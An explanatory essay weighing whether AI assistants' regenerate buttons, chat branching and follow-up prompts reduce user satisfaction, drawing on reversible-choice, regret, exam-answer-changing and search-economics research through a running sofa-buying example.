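# Does AI that keeps every decision open to revision make users worse off?

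## What it means for an AI assistant to keep a decision open

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can produce another answer to the same request in seconds, with almost no effort from the person asking. They can also rework a plan after the person has settled on it, or end a reply with an offer to look again. These abilities increase a decision's revisability, meaning how easily a person can reopen it. Some psychological research gives reason to doubt that more revisability can only help, even though people can ignore options they don't want. In some experiments, people who could change their minds ended up liking what they had chosen less than people who could not. Most of that research predates AI assistants and involved choices of things like photographs and chocolates, so a large part of the question is how far the findings apply to decisions made with AI.

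Suppose Ruth needs a sofa. She tells an assistant her budget, the width of her hallway and that she owns a dog, and it suggests ten sofas. Two would do, but she asks for more because asking is easy, and gets ten others. She orders a grey two-seater from the second list, and the shop accepts returns for thirty days. That evening the assistant asks whether she would like to compare it with some newer models.

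### Undoing, more options, and being asked again

"Keeping a decision open" means three separate things in Ruth's case. She can return the sofa. She has seen twenty sofas when she might have seen ten, and could see more. And a message has prompted her to reconsider when she would otherwise have been thinking about something else.

None of these requires the others. A clearance warehouse can have three hundred sofas and a no-returns policy, while a small shop with two sofas might take either one back. Ruth's sister can prompt her to reconsider by asking "are you sure about the grey?" even when the shop refuses returns and has nothing else in stock.

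Researchers who study reversible decisions (choices a person knows she can exchange or undo) typically hold the options fixed and vary whether people can swap. Those who study choice overload, a fall in satisfaction or willingness to choose caused by having more options, vary the number of options and usually don't look at whether people can undo their choice. If people turn out to be less pleased with returnable purchases, Ruth can't infer from that whether ten more sofas would have the same effect, and neither finding is much evidence about the evening message.

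An assistant also has much more power over some of these than others. It can supply alternatives and reminders almost without limit, but the shop decides whether the sofa can go back. OpenAI's current guide for shoppers, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, advises buyers to check return and warranty policies with the merchant. So Ruth could in principle keep getting alternatives to a sofa she can't return. She can still undo any choice in a cover letter or an unbooked holiday plan, and the assistant's design matters a good deal more there.

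### How current assistants do it

The clearest example is regeneration, which means asking an AI system for another answer to the same request. Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), Amazon Web Services' guidance for people who build chat interfaces, explains that the user presses a button and the model runs again on exactly the same prompt and conversation. The new answer can differ because a language model's output is partly random, which Cloudscape compares to reshuffling a deck of cards. Typing "try again" is different because the model receives a new message and interprets it in context.

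This difference affects whether the extra options are worth anything. If Ruth presses the button, her second list of sofas is just another selection from the same pool. If she writes that the first ten were too deep for her hallway, the second list reflects something she has learned about what she needs. The difference is easy to miss because both lists look like "ten more sofas" on the screen.

Products also differ in what happens to the old answer. In Cloudscape's pattern, the new response replaces the original and the system removes every message that came after it, so the user can't go back to them. Gemini keeps the old versions. According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, users can regenerate only the most recent response in a chat, but they can switch between its versions using the arrows below it. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* explains that they can also edit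 a prompt, and Gemini then regenerates the response to match. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot chat* (2025) announced a similar feature that lets programmers toggle between versions of a message and its reply to see which works best. Some interfaces also let users choose how the new response should differ. Dartmouth's help page *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* lists "Add Details" and "More Concise" next to "Try Again".

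ChatGPT has a retry menu under each response, which OpenAI simplified in March 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. It is less clear whether the earlier answer survives a retry. On OpenAI's user forum, ZhurinovBeket asked where the numbered alternatives had gone (*Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*), and a reply said that the "Try again" button now overwrites the previous answer. In another thread, *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a user complained that sending a new message locked all the earlier ones. Both posts are undated and OpenAI changes its interface often, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT today. They do show that AI doesn't always keep everything open, and that some users mind when it doesn't.

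ChatGPT lets users keep two lines of thought open by branching a chat. *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade*, published by Tom's Guide in September 2025, reported that a user can fork a chat at any message and follow the new thread while the original stays intact. There is some demand for this. Mohitupa proposed such a feature in detail in *Branching conversations for long-term learning and projects*, and another forum member replied that it already existed. Ruth could pursue sofas in one branch and a pair of armchairs in another without formally abandoning either.

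When shopping, people can ask ChatGPT to compare products, explain the trade-offs, suggest alternatives or adjust results that don't suit them. Since October 2026 they can also save any product to a list of favourites or a folder. The green sofa Ruth turned down stays in her folder after she places her order, and she can return to it with one click, though that may do no harm.

Prompts to reconsider are the most varied group, and the one where OpenAI has changed direction most. When OpenAI launched its shopping tool, *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) said that Pulse, a feature for Pro subscribers, could suggest buyer's guides unasked, such as one on accessories for someone who had been discussing e-bikes. OpenAI announced the end of Pulse in June 2026 and moved such updates into scheduled tasks, where the user asks ChatGPT to watch for something and hears back only when there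 is something worth reporting. Other features have since gone further. From August 2026 some paying users could see homepage suggestions drawn from their past conversations. In October OpenAI began testing a tool in Codex, its coding product, that drafts the user's next message in the text box. That month some American subscribers could also start receiving unprompted texts from a "dot", an always-on agent that works between conversations.

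Ruth's evening message goes a little beyond this, because OpenAI's shopping guide doesn't describe any message sent after an order. But if Ruth herself had scheduled a task such as "tell me if a better sofa comes up" on Monday and forgotten about it by Thursday, the effect would be much the same.

In March 2026, however, OpenAI cut down on teaser phrases such as "If you want…" at the end of replies, and the default model it released in May asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. OpenAI presents both changes as improvements in tone and concision and does not connect them with helping users settle on a choice. It is also not obvious how users can turn such offers off. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that the "Want me to" offers continued after its writer disabled a setting for follow-up suggestions.

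This kind of product documentation can show that a button exists, but it doesn't report how often people press it while making a decision or how they feel about the decision afterwards.

### What "worse off" can mean

If all this does leave Ruth worse off, that could mean she is less satisfied with the grey sofa than she would have been if she had seen one list and bought from it. It could also mean she has more regret, which is not quite the same, because regret involves a comparison. Ruth can be comfortable on the grey sofa and still wish she had bought the green one.

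It could also mean that Ruth made a poorer choice. Decision quality is how well the chosen option serves a person's aims, regardless of how she feels about it. A sofa that fits through the hallway, stays within the budget and can withstand her dog is a good choice for Ruth even if she is in a bad mood about it. She may also have lost time and attention, which is easy to overlook because the assistant writes a list in seconds. If Ruth spends two minutes on each sofa, each new list of ten takes her twenty minutes to read.

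Decision quality and liking can move in opposite directions. The second list may have got Ruth a better sofa that she likes less, and choosing it took her an evening. Much of the psychological research measures liking, probably because it is easy to ask about. Measuring decision quality requires a standard for the right choice, and with a poster or a box of chocolates there may be none beyond the person's own taste. So someone who cares mostly about getting the right sofa could accept every finding that reversible choices please people less and still reasonably want the thirty days.

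### Three ideas from psychology

Most of the worry about reversible choices rests on a supposed mechanism called dissonance reduction. When Ruth takes the grey sofa, she gives up whatever was good about the green one, which is uncomfortable to dwell on. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, from the 1950s, predicts that she will ease the discomfort by coming to like the grey sofa more and the green one less. In *Affective Forecasting*, a 2005 review, the psychologists Wilson and Gilbert count this among the defences of a "psychological immune system" that works largely outside awareness. They argue that a shopper has a stronger motive to make the best of a sweater she cannot return than of one she can. They use the sweater only as an illustration, and cite as evidence work that Gilbert and Jane Ebert published in 2002, in which students chose photographs to keep.

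Affective forecasting is predicting how one will feel about a future outcome. According to Wilson and Gilbert, people are good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant but much worse at predicting how strongly they will feel and for how long. College students expected that being assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory would make a large difference to their happiness a year later, but the two groups ended up almost equally happy. This is partly because people do not foresee how they will rationalise what happens to them. In another experiment, people who failed to get a job were less upset ten minutes later if a single capricious interviewer had rejected them than if a whole team had, presumably because one person's judgment is easier to dismiss. They had not expected it to matter who rejected them.

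This weakens the defence that people ask for open decisions. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced branching, he said it came "by popular request", and no doubt it did. But if people misjudge how they will feel about a choice they can revise, their requests are poor evidence that being able to revise it will make them more satisfied. The requests might still be decent evidence about other benefits they want, such as a better answer or less lost work. The forecasting research is about feelings, and Ruth may know very well that she is bad at judging the size of a sofa from a picture.

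The last idea is the difference between maximisers, who look for the best option, and satisficers, who stop at one that is good enough. The word "satisficer" goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Few people are purely one or the other, and someone can agonise over sofas but buy the first kettle she sees. If Ruth had been satisficing, she would have stopped at the first list, which had two sofas that were good enough. A maximiser in a furniture showroom eventually runs out of sofas to compare, but she can keep asking an AI assistant for more by pressing regenerate. This is a reason to expect maximisers to have a harder time with AI assistants, but it is an inference from how the two kinds of search work, and reasoning alone can't establish it.

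### The positions

One view is that open decisions harm people, because someone who can always revise puts less effort into coming to like what she has and spends more time shopping. Another is that open decisions help, because people learn things after they choose, and being able to act on what they learn has value in itself, which economists call option value. A third is that assistants should help people settle some decisions but not others, depending on what there is still to learn and how bad a mistake would be.

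People who take this last view have an interest in choice closure, the sense that a decision is final and need not be revisited. Experimenters have tried to produce it with acts as small as shutting a menu. People with this view could consistently tell Ruth to keep her thirty days, since a week of sitting on the sofa will teach her something about it, but to do without the message that evening, when she has not yet sat on it.

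## The case that open decisions leave people less satisfied

For the thirty days that Ruth can return her grey sofa, she has a reason to look for faults in it. If the shop had refused returns, finding a fault would only have annoyed her, and she would probably have stopped looking. Those who think open decisions do harm believe that people generally come to terms with a choice much more readily when they can't reverse it. They also think people don't foresee this, which would explain why so many ask to be able to change their minds.

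The idea that people come to accept what they cannot change goes back at least to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that people "sooner or later, accommodate themselves to whatever becomes their permanent situation". Gilbert and Ebert (2002) quote this in *Decisions and Revisions* and add that people who are unhappy with an outcome first try to change it, and change how they see it only when that fails. For example, people look for another date after a dull evening with one, but after a dull evening with a spouse they are more likely to decide that he is good-hearted.

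Their other example is a small red sports car. An owner who can't return it may come to enjoy the cramped cabin because it feels like a space capsule. A buyer with a refund clause still has to decide whether to keep the car, so for her the cabin is a reason to send it back. She may well keep it, but by then she will have learned that its good points only just outweigh its bad ones, and she can't easily forget that. If this is right, the refund clause leaves her less satisfied with the car even after the clause has lapsed.

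The second half of the view is about how well people predict their own feelings, and the rejected job applicants in Wilson and Gilbert's review are one example of people predicting wrongly. Gilbert and Ebert describe a similar experiment, in which an unflattering personality assessment upset people less when it came from a computer than from a clinician. People who only predicted their reaction expected to be equally upset either way.

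Gilbert and Ebert point out that people pay for the right to return things, for instance by shopping at expensive boutiques with easy returns when a discount store sells the same things with no returns. They accept that this is often worth the money, since a few days of driving teaches a buyer a lot about a car. But they object that the buyer doesn't expect to grow fond of a car she can't return, so she doesn't consider that she is giving up this fondness when she pays for a refund clause.

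Gilbert and Ebert could not have predicted the result from dissonance theory alone. Someone who can swap her choice is less certain of what she will end up with, which should weaken dissonance reduction. But she has also, in a sense, chosen twice, first by picking the item and then by deciding not to swap it, and a stronger sense of having chosen should strengthen dissonance reduction. Gilbert and Ebert therefore put more weight on the claim about foresight, which the theory doesn't address.

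### The photography course

To test both claims, Gilbert and Ebert taught a photography course to 64 Harvard undergraduates. Each student took twelve photographs of things that mattered to them at the university, picked two, and learned to print them in a ninety-minute darkroom session. The students then rated on a 17-point scale how much they preferred one print to the other. After the rating, the experimenter told them that the project's headquarters in England kept one print from each student on file, and asked which print they would give up.

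The experimenter told some students, chosen at random, that they could change their minds. She would keep the print for a few days and phone on the fourth day to ask whether they wanted to swap. She told the others that their print would go to England that night.

Some students in each group then predicted how they would feel about the two prints four days later. The rest lived with their choice and rated the prints again by email, on average just under three days after the session. Gilbert and Ebert left out two forecasters who refused to part with a print, six students who replied after the swapping period had ended, and the one student who swapped. That left 30 forecasters, 13 students who lived with a final choice, and 12 who lived with a reversible one.

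The students whose choice was final came to favour the print they had kept more than the students who could swap did. If reversibility made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred. The forecasters expected no gap. The result is striking because the twelve people who could swap got no use out of the option and hadn't expected to. When asked how likely they were to want an exchange, they answered 2.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9.

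Gilbert and Ebert sent a second email about a week later, when the chance to swap had been gone for several days. Preferences had barely moved since the first email, although the difference between the groups, measured from the starting point, was now only marginally significant. The second email matters more to this view than the first, because if a return period made Ruth less satisfied only while it lasted, she could wait for it to end. The replies suggest that waiting may not be enough, but they came an average of eleven days after the darkroom session, so they don't show whether the effect would last for the years that people keep a sofa.

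The reason the groups differed is less clear. In his short Edge essay *The Benefit of Being Able to Change My Mind*, Gilbert later explained that people who could undo a decision considered its good and bad features, while people who couldn't concentrated on the good ones. That is a sensible reading, but the photography study measured how much students liked their prints, not which features they thought about. The students who could swap their prints may have been more critical of them, but they reported thinking about them almost exactly as much as the other students did.

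The participants did not seem to notice anything wrong either. When the experimenters told both groups about the other arrangement and asked whether they would have preferred it, the groups were about equally content with their own. This fits the claim that the loss of satisfaction is hard to notice, and it also means we would learn very little by asking Ruth whether she minds having thirty days.

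The rating scale is also limited because it compares one print with the other, so a student could move up it by liking the kept print more or by liking the lost print less. If Ruth felt the same about the grey sofa but came to like the green one less, she would show the same effect, and it isn't obvious that she would be any happier.

Gilbert had believed that love causes marriage, but the experiments led him to think that marriage might also cause love, so he went home and proposed to his girlfriend. He reports that he loves her more as his wife than he did when she was his girlfriend. A footnote in the 2002 paper cites a suggestion by the psychologist David Myers that Americans had become less satisfied with their marriages over twenty-five years because divorce had become more acceptable. Much else about American marriage changed in that period, so this example illustrates the idea but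 does little to support it.

### The posters

The photography study left open an alternative explanation. The students knew whether their decision was final before they made it. Someone who knows she can't swap might look harder at both prints and choose the one that suits her better. She would like it more a few days later because she had chosen well, even if finality had no effect on how she adjusted afterwards.

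Gilbert and Ebert dealt with this in Study 2a by waiting until people had chosen before telling them whether they could change their minds. Sixty students ranked nine art posters by how much they liked them. The experimenter then said she had spare copies of the posters they had ranked third and fourth, and let them pick one to take home. After they chose, she told them, again at random, either that the choice was final or that they could exchange the poster at any time in the next month. Some students then spent fifteen minutes writing about the posters and ranked all nine again. As before, others skipped this step and predicted how they would rank the posters after the fifteen minutes.

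Students who actually made a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 of a place higher afterwards, on average, while those who could exchange theirs ranked it almost exactly as before. The forecasters again expected reversibility to make no difference. Nobody knew about the exchange policy when choosing, so more careful choosing can't explain the difference between the groups, which must have arisen after the choice.

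The two announcements differed in more than the exchange policy, though. In the final condition, the experimenter said she wanted to check that the student was sure. In the reversible condition, she just mentioned that the student could change their choice. Students in the final condition therefore had a chance to confirm their choice, and confirming a choice out loud might make people like it more, whether or not they can exchange it. This matters for AI assistants because they can also ask people whether they are sure, but usually without making the decision final.

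The rankings also didn't capture everything that students wanted from a poster. Twelve of the 29 who lived with their choice took the poster they had ranked fourth when they could have had the third. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that some may have already owned the third-ranked one or wanted a present for a roommate. They found the same pattern when they left these students out. *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a later experiment with the same procedure. That experiment found the effect among satisficers but the opposite among maximisers.

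### Asking for the less satisfying version

If people don't foresee that a reversible choice will leave them less satisfied, they should prefer one when offered it. In Study 2b, an experimenter stopped 89 students outside the dining halls and gave them candy and two dollars to read a description of the poster study. They read about two versions, one in which the choice was final and one in which they could swap for a month. When asked which they would rather take part in, 66.3% chose the reversible version, and 84.3% said the average student would prefer it.

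Most students chose to be able to change their minds, even though other students with that option had grown no fonder of their posters. For people who think openness does harm, this is a practical problem because it suggests that people don't recognise the harm. If they did, they would sometimes turn the option down, and shops and software companies would have some reason to offer choices that can't be reversed. As it is, companies that give people what they ask for will keep adding ways to reconsider, and customers will welcome them.

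However, a third of the students chose the final version, and the study didn't record anyone's reasons. Someone who wanted the month to exchange the poster might have valued the month for its own sake, or wanted to see the poster on her wall first, so she wasn't necessarily mistaken about her feelings. The preference looks like an error only when combined with the forecasts in the other two studies, where people expected reversibility not to affect how much they liked an item, but it apparently did.

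Gilbert and Ebert add that shops rely on this. A shop can afford a generous returns policy because most dissatisfied customers never return anything, and it can make returns harder by requiring original tags or delaying refunds. Its customers may get the worst result, because they still feel the purchase is open but seldom exchange it for a better product.

### Regret among people who do change

Hardly anyone in the photography study changed their mind, so it can't show what happens to people who do, which matters for an assistant that makes revising easy. *Revisions and Regret* (Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen, 2013) studied people who did change their minds, in three games played against a computer. The computer stood in for another player, so these were not experiments on AI assistants.

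One of the three experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Science Norway's *The cost of changing your mind* reports that 109 students took part, with a gift certificate at stake, and that half of them could revise their first proposal. The students rated their regret after learning whether the computer they played against had accepted, and again a week later. The other experiments used a trust game and a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the standard Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, sees the host open a losing one, and may then switch to the remaining door, which raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three.

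In all three games Kirkebøen and colleagues studied, players who changed their minds reported much stronger regret than players who didn't, even though those who changed did equally well in two of the games and better in the third. Because worse outcomes don't explain this regret, the finding is stronger than the familiar one that people blame themselves for abandoning a right answer. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) describes that pattern in exams. Students who change an answer usually gain marks, yet they blame themselves more for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for sticking with a wrong one.

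Kirkebøen offered Science Norway two possible reasons. Someone who changes her mind can imagine that the option she abandoned would have turned out better. She has probably also compared more options than someone who stuck with her first idea, and so has more to regret. Both reasons would apply to Ruth if she exchanged the grey sofa for the green one.

One objection is that these players chose to change their minds, and people who do so may differ from people who don't in ways that also make them regretful. Ruth's sister never reconsiders anything and never regrets anything, but that doesn't mean Ruth could become equally serene by refusing to reconsider.

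Kirkebøen and colleagues checked for differences of this kind and found that neither gender nor a general tendency to feel regret or to maximise accounted for the result. Kirkebøen also told Science Norway that the effort people had put into deciding couldn't explain it. This makes it less likely that the players who changed their decisions were just people prone to regret.

But it doesn't rule out a narrower version of the objection. Even if Ruth is no more prone to regret than anyone else, she may have had doubts about this particular sofa, and those doubts could both lead her to change her decision and leave her unhappy afterwards. Vasaasen (2009), in *Regret in decision making*, a master's thesis that Kirkebøen supervised, reports three similar experiments. In the first two, players who changed their decisions reported more regret than the others even before they knew the outcome. Changing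 may have caused that early regret or resulted from it. Kirkebøen and Teigen (2011), in *Pre‐outcome regret*, argue that people often regret a decision before they know its outcome, which makes it quite possible that the regret came first.

The main finding compares people who changed their decisions with people who kept them. Participants made that choice themselves, so the comparison is subject to self-selection. Comparing everyone who could revise with everyone who couldn't would help, because the experimenters assigned people to those groups.

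Some experiments avoid the problem by assigning doubt at random. Van de Calseyde, Zeelenberg and Evers (2018), in *The impact of doubt on the experience of regret*, asked 403 people to imagine booking a hotel in India that turned out worse than the one they had passed over. Some read that they had never questioned the booking, and others that they had started to doubt it afterwards. The second group expected more regret, averaging 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.00 for the first group. Doubt before the booking made no reliable difference.

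In a second experiment, 301 people guessed which of two colours another player, John, had picked, with a small bonus for guessing right. Half of them read that John knew the rules and would profit if they guessed wrong, which made them doubt their guess more. The experimenters then told everyone they were wrong. Average regret on a nine-point scale was 6.26 among people who had read this about John and 5.75 among the rest. The difference is small, and losing to someone who was trying to fool them may itself have added to people's regret. Still, the two experiments make it plausible that doubting a decision after making it adds to regret when things go badly. Doubt also had a benefit in another of the experiments, a trivia quiz, where people who had doubted an answer felt more relief when it turned out to be right.

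I would not, then, put much weight on the claim that changing one's mind is what hurts.

Part of the dissatisfaction that follows a change probably comes from the doubt surrounding it. This does little to weaken the case that open decisions leave people less satisfied, and may strengthen it, because Ruth could then regret a sofa she never swapped if something kept making her doubt it. Van de Calseyde and colleagues found that people expect doubt to have this effect. Asked about two investors who had missed out on the same sum, most people thought the one who had switched shares would feel worse than the one who had kept his. But when only the one who kept his shares had doubted his decision, most thought he would feel worse.

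Keeping what one has does not always protect against regret either. Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig (2023), in *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, pooled 33 comparisons and found that people who kept the existing option regretted it less, by a little under half a standard deviation. But when people had already had a bad experience with that option, keeping it was associated with considerably more regret. Only four comparisons support this reversal, but it makes sense. If Ruth's last sofa fell apart and she bought another from the same maker, she is unlikely to take comfort in having stayed with that maker.

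### From posters to assistants

People who hold this view would argue that AI assistants make it easy to reopen decisions that people would once have let drop. On this view, people like a choice less when they can reopen it, and regret the outcome more when they do. Since they don't foresee either effect, they will keep asking for retry buttons and new suggestions, and be a little less satisfied with many things. None of the experiments above measured people using an AI assistant, so each step of this argument needs its own evidence.

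Gilbert and Ebert varied only the right to swap, so one step in the argument is to extend their result to an assistant that also adds new alternatives and reminders. Perhaps seeing a new sofa on the screen unsettles Ruth more than a returns policy does, because it gives her something definite to switch to. It might also have no effect if she has stopped caring about sofas by then. An experiment to test this would have to keep the returns policy fixed and vary only what the assistant shows buyers after the purchase.

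The experiments also compared reversible choices with final ones, whereas most people who shop with an assistant can already reverse their choices, and the assistant makes those choices somewhat easier to revisit. The assistant adds little harm if most of the harm comes from being able to reverse a choice at all, but it could add a lot if the harm grows each time someone is invited to look again. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they only compared students who could reverse their choice with students who couldn't.

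The argument also depends on what people are choosing. A student is likely to grow fond of a print she made in a darkroom of something she cares about. It is less clear that people grow fond of a cover letter, or lose much if they don't, since its purpose is to get an interview. The argument is more promising for things people live with, such as furniture, or for a two-week holiday. Even in those cases, researchers need to measure whether people grow fond of a plan that an assistant wrote in ten seconds.

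To support the claim about regret, researchers would still need to show that assistants lead people to doubt or change more of their decisions, and that this makes them feel worse about the results. Counting how often users press "Try again" would not be enough, since some press it because the first answer was bad. A useful experiment would prompt randomly selected users to reconsider after they had made a decision, then ask both prompted and unprompted users about their choice some weeks later.

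Researchers also need to test separately whether users can foresee how the chance to revise will affect their satisfaction. Gilbert and Ebert's students had probably never chosen between a final and a reversible poster before, while someone who uses an assistant every day revises things constantly and might learn how that affects her. Researchers could ask some users to predict how satisfied they will be with and without the chance to revise, then compare those predictions with the satisfaction other users report.

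Finally, the lost satisfaction has to outweigh what people gain by revising. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* gives reason for caution, because students who changed their exam answers mostly got better marks, however they felt about the changes that went wrong. Gilbert and Ebert say that being able to change may well leave people more satisfied when they have to choose a home, a job or a marriage partner without knowing much beforehand. They also allow that some people simply enjoy knowing they could change their minds.

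## The case that freedom to revise leaves people better off

If the grey sofa from the second list suits Ruth much better than the two acceptable ones on the first, she spent the extra twenty minutes well, even if she likes it a little less than she would if she couldn't return it. People who think open decisions help would add that she may learn something in the next thirty days that makes another sofa the better choice. Economists have worked out how much more options and the chance to change their mind should be worth to someone who uses them sensibly, and other researchers have tested whether people who revise their decisions do better.

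### When to stop looking

In the standard economic model of search, Ruth looks at one sofa at a time. Quality varies at random. She knows roughly how good sofas are in general, but not how good the next one will be. Each look takes the same amount of time and effort, which economists call *c*. She can stop whenever she likes and take the best sofa she has seen, even if she passed it over earlier.

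Her best strategy is to set a standard, *z*, and stop as soon as a sofa meets it. The better her best sofa so far, the less she can expect to gain from another look, because the next sofa is less likely to beat it. If it doesn't, she has spent *c* and gained nothing. The right standard is the quality at which the expected improvement from one more look equals *c*.

To put numbers on this, suppose that quality follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) and that we measure it in standard deviations from the average. An average sofa then scores 0, and a sofa that scores 1 is better than about 84% of the others. The cost is in the same units, so a *c* of 0.10 means Ruth would accept a sofa a tenth of a standard deviation worse to avoid looking at another. Her standard solves

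φ(z) − z[1 − Φ(z)] = c

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of sofas that score below z. The left-hand side is the improvement she can expect from one more look when her best sofa so far scores exactly z.

| Cost of each look | Standard (z) | Average number of looks | Average quality of the sofa she takes | Average total cost | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
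| 0.10 | 0.90 | 5.45 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 1.66 | 20.8 | 2.08 | 0.42 | 1.66 |

If looking at each sofa takes 0.10 units of effort, Ruth should take the first one that scores about 0.90 or higher, which means looking at about 5 on average. If an assistant cuts the effort to 0.02 units per sofa, she should wait for a score of about 1.66 or higher, which means looking at about 21. She sees nearly four times as many sofas but spends less effort in total, because each look takes a fifth as much.

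In both rows, her result minus the cost of looking equals her standard, z. At z she is indifferent between stopping and carrying on, so carrying on must also be worth z to her. Her prospects are the same before every look, so searching was worth z when she began. A lower cost of looking always raises z, so in this model it always leaves her better off.

Ruth would gain even if she kept the same standard. If she still stopped at 0.90 when each look took only 0.02 in effort, she would get an equally good sofa with less effort and end up with a net value of about 1.34. Raising her standard to 1.66 adds the rest of the gain.

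Anyone who thinks easy access to alternatives harms people therefore has to say which of the model's assumptions is false. It may be the assumption that Ruth stops looking at the right point. Suppose each look takes 0.02 off her final score, but she holds out for a sofa that scores at least 2.5. She will look at about 161 sofas on average and end up with −0.40, which is worse than if she had bought the first one she saw. This could easily happen to a maximiser, or to someone who forgets to count the time she spends reading.

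But easy search leaves her worse off than well-judged harder search only if she sets her standard much too high. She would have to hold out for a score above about 2.27, which roughly one sofa in 85 reaches.

The model also assumes that each look is a fresh draw from the whole range of sofas, and that Ruth can tell how good each one is. If regenerating mostly brings back sofas she has already seen, looking is worth less than she thinks. If she judges from photographs, she will sometimes be wrong, and she has probably overrated the sofa she likes best out of twenty. It will probably still be better than the best of five, but fall further short of what she expected.

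Another assumption is that the sofa is worth the same to Ruth however many others she has seen and whether or not she can return it. Gilbert and Ebert's experiments challenge the part about returns. But cutting the cost from 0.10 to 0.02 is worth 0.76 standard deviations of sofa quality to Ruth, so being able to return the sofa would have to reduce her liking for it by at least that much to cancel the gain. The experiments can't show whether it does, because a poster's rank can't be converted into units of sofa quality.

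Finally, in the model, Ruth decides for herself whether to take each look. The message that evening takes that decision away from her, so the model gives no reason to think the message helps.

### The value of being able to change

The search model stops when Ruth chooses, but she will know more about the sofa once she has sat on it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it suits her and is worth $300 more to her than she paid, and a 30% chance that it hurts her back and is worth $400 less. If the sale is final, her expected gain is 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $400, or $90.

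Now suppose she can return it for a $50 collection fee. If it hurts her back, she loses $50 instead of $400, so her expected gain rises from $90 to $195 (0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $50). The $105 difference is the option value of the return policy, and the most she should be willing to pay for it.

The policy's value depends heavily on how likely she is to discover a problem. If the chance of a bad back were 2%, it would be worth only $7. The value also depends on whether she acts on what she discovers. If she would get round to returning a painful sofa only half the time, the $105 would fall to $52.50.

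A return policy can also make a risky purchase worth trying. If the odds were even, Ruth would lose $50 on average by buying the sofa in a final sale but gain $125 on average if she could return it, so she should buy it only with the return policy.

This arithmetic suggests that Gilbert and Ebert tested reversibility in a case where it had little value. Their photography students already knew both prints well, so even a slight drop in how much they liked their print could outweigh the benefit of being able to swap it. People who buy sofas from pictures still have much more to learn about them.

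Gilbert and Ebert accept that the freedom to revise is worth having for decisions where "the odds of making a truly dreadful mistake" are large. But they suspect that people often want it when they are unlikely to benefit, as Ruth would if she paid $20 for the return policy worth $7. So the two sides disagree about how often this freedom is worth having.

AI assistants can add option value by making it easier to act on new information. If Ruth learns that the museum she planned her holiday around is closed on Tuesdays, an assistant can rework the whole week in seconds, when she might otherwise have put up with a bad Tuesday. But asking for another plan without having learned anything new has no option value and is at best another look, of the kind the search model describes.

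### Whether changed answers are better answers

Multiple-choice exams are a convenient way to test whether revising improves decisions, because each question has a right answer and the erased mark shows what the student chose first. About three in four students think that changing answers lowers their score, according to Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues. In a survey at Texas A&M University, 55% of teaching staff agreed, and 16% thought it would raise scores.

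Students who change their exam answers gain more often than they lose. In *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, Wirtz and colleagues report 3,291 changed answers on the midterms of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois. Of these, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another. The net gain was about half a correct answer per student, which is small but took little effort. They add that a review of 33 earlier studies found none in which changing answers left test takers worse off.

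They also gave people hard questions from university entrance exams, let them mark two answers when they were unsure, and asked which had been their first instinct. People who stuck with their first instinct were wrong more often than people who switched, but afterwards they remembered it the other way round.

If people remember their revisions as going worse than they did, they will probably revise too rarely and miss much of the benefit of being free to revise. Supporters of open decisions can reply that this is a reason to help people revise more rather than remove the option.

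However, counts of changed answers cover only people who decided to change. Kim (2019), in *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams*, separates changing an answer from going back to check it. Students who changed answers gained by it, but students who kept theirs would have lost marks if made to change them, since many were right and knew it. Whether people gain from the chance to check matters more, because a school can give students that chance without telling them what to do with it.

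Kim examined the maths tests of 71,902 fourth-grade pupils. On 52 of the 53 questions, more pupils changed a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse, so checking helped those who did it. On the remaining question, 595 pupils corrected a mistake and 1,238 changed a right answer to a wrong one. Kim didn't have the wording of that question, so the cause is unknown.

The answer sheets can't show whether pupils who didn't check their answers would have gained from checking too. For every question, the data alone are consistent with checking either helping or harming the group as a whole. To conclude that checking generally helps, Kim has to assume that more of the pupils who didn't check would have fixed a mistake than spoiled a right answer. This seems reasonable for children who are trying to do well, but it can't be tested with answer sheets. In 2011 another team reported that changing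 answers lowered scores at every level of ability, but Kim notes that the team later acknowledged a flaw in its analysis.

Students also seem to have some idea of which answers to reconsider. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, students taking a real psychology exam marked each answer as "guess" or "known". Most of their revisions ended in a correct answer, and more than half of the answers they were least sure of but kept were wrong. A student who revises only her guesses is therefore using her time fairly well.

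In *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computerized Fixed-Item Vocabulary Tests*, people who were allowed to review changed only 3.63% of their answers. They made 2.25 changes from wrong to right for each one from right to wrong, and most people who changed anything improved their score. But allowing review made the test take 35% longer. The extra time may be worthwhile for a university entrance exam, but it would not be for a small purchase such as a kettle.

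Stone, Mattingley and Rangelov (2022) reviewed research on changes of mind, from split-second judgments about what people see to exam answers. They found that across these tasks people change their minds fairly rarely, and when they do, they are usually correcting an error. One explanation is that people keep weighing evidence after they commit to an answer. The time and energy a change takes can also bias them towards their first answer. Stone and colleagues caution that researchers understand quick perceptual judgments much better than the complex decisions of everyday life.

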